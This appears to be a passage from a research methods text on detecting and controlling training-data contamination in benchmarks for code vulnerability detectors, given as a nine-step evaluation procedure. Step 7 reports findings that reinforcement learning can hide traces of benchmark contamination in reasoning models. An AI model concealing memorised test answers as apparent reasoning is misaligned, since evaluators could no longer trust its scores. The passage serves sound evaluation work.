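*BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) divides contamination control into two layers. The first detects near-duplicates in the training data, filters boilerplate and weights records by similarity score. The second applies statistical tests to a system's outputs to find results that genuine reasoning would be unlikely to produce at the observed accuracy. In the paper's experiments, overlap between training and test records inflated performance, and the inflation disappeared on records without overlap.

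The first layer requires access to the training data, so a tester can apply it to a trained detector but can apply only the second layer to a commercial prompted model. The following procedure uses both layers.

1. Record the exact version and training cutoff of every system, including the base model of each trained detector. Use the latest cutoff as the dividing date for all of them, since an item can be clean for one model and risky for another, as in JavaVulBench.
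2. Collect vulnerabilities from both sides of that date, preferably from the same projects. Date them by the first public fix, and apply one labelling rule throughout. Check a random sample of labels from each period by hand.
3. Clean the detector's training data, which is BenchGuard's first layer. Ignore spacing and attached tags when looking for copies, search for near-duplicates as well, and include any corpus from an earlier training stage. Keep each commit in one part of the split and train only on commits older than the test items.
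4. Choose prompts, solved examples and alarm thresholds on a separate validation set, then freeze them. Lu and Lagaisse set a good example here: when they used a function as a solved example, they removed both its vulnerable and its patched version from the test.
5. Give both systems the same code. Many small detectors read only the first 512 tokens, and about half the vulnerable functions in the datasets that Evertz and colleagues measured are longer. Li and colleagues found that 27% of PrimeVul's pairs have the same visible text in both versions after such a cut, so no detector could tell those apart.
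6. Run every system on both periods, and train the detector several times from different random starting points. Yadav and Wilson saw exact-match rates differ by a factor of more than 1.5 between runs. Include a simple baseline, since a classical pipeline beat an ensemble of five neural models by more than 13 points in the work of Mahmud and colleagues.
7. Test the outputs for signs of memory, using BenchGuard's second layer and the probes described in earlier sections. A negative result does not clear a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can hide the traces of earlier contamination, and that contaminating an advanced model with worked reasoning leaves little evidence.
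8. Report the score on the full test set and the score on post-cutoff items separately, each with its interval, the number of CVEs and the share of vulnerable functions. Give recall, the false-alarm rate and the share of pairs judged correctly as well as F1. Describe the full score as possibly contaminated, and call it an upper bound only if the conditions above hold.
9. Base the ranking for new code on the post-cutoff scores. Report the extra drop alongside them, and name contamination as its cause only after checking the assumptions behind the two-by-two comparison.
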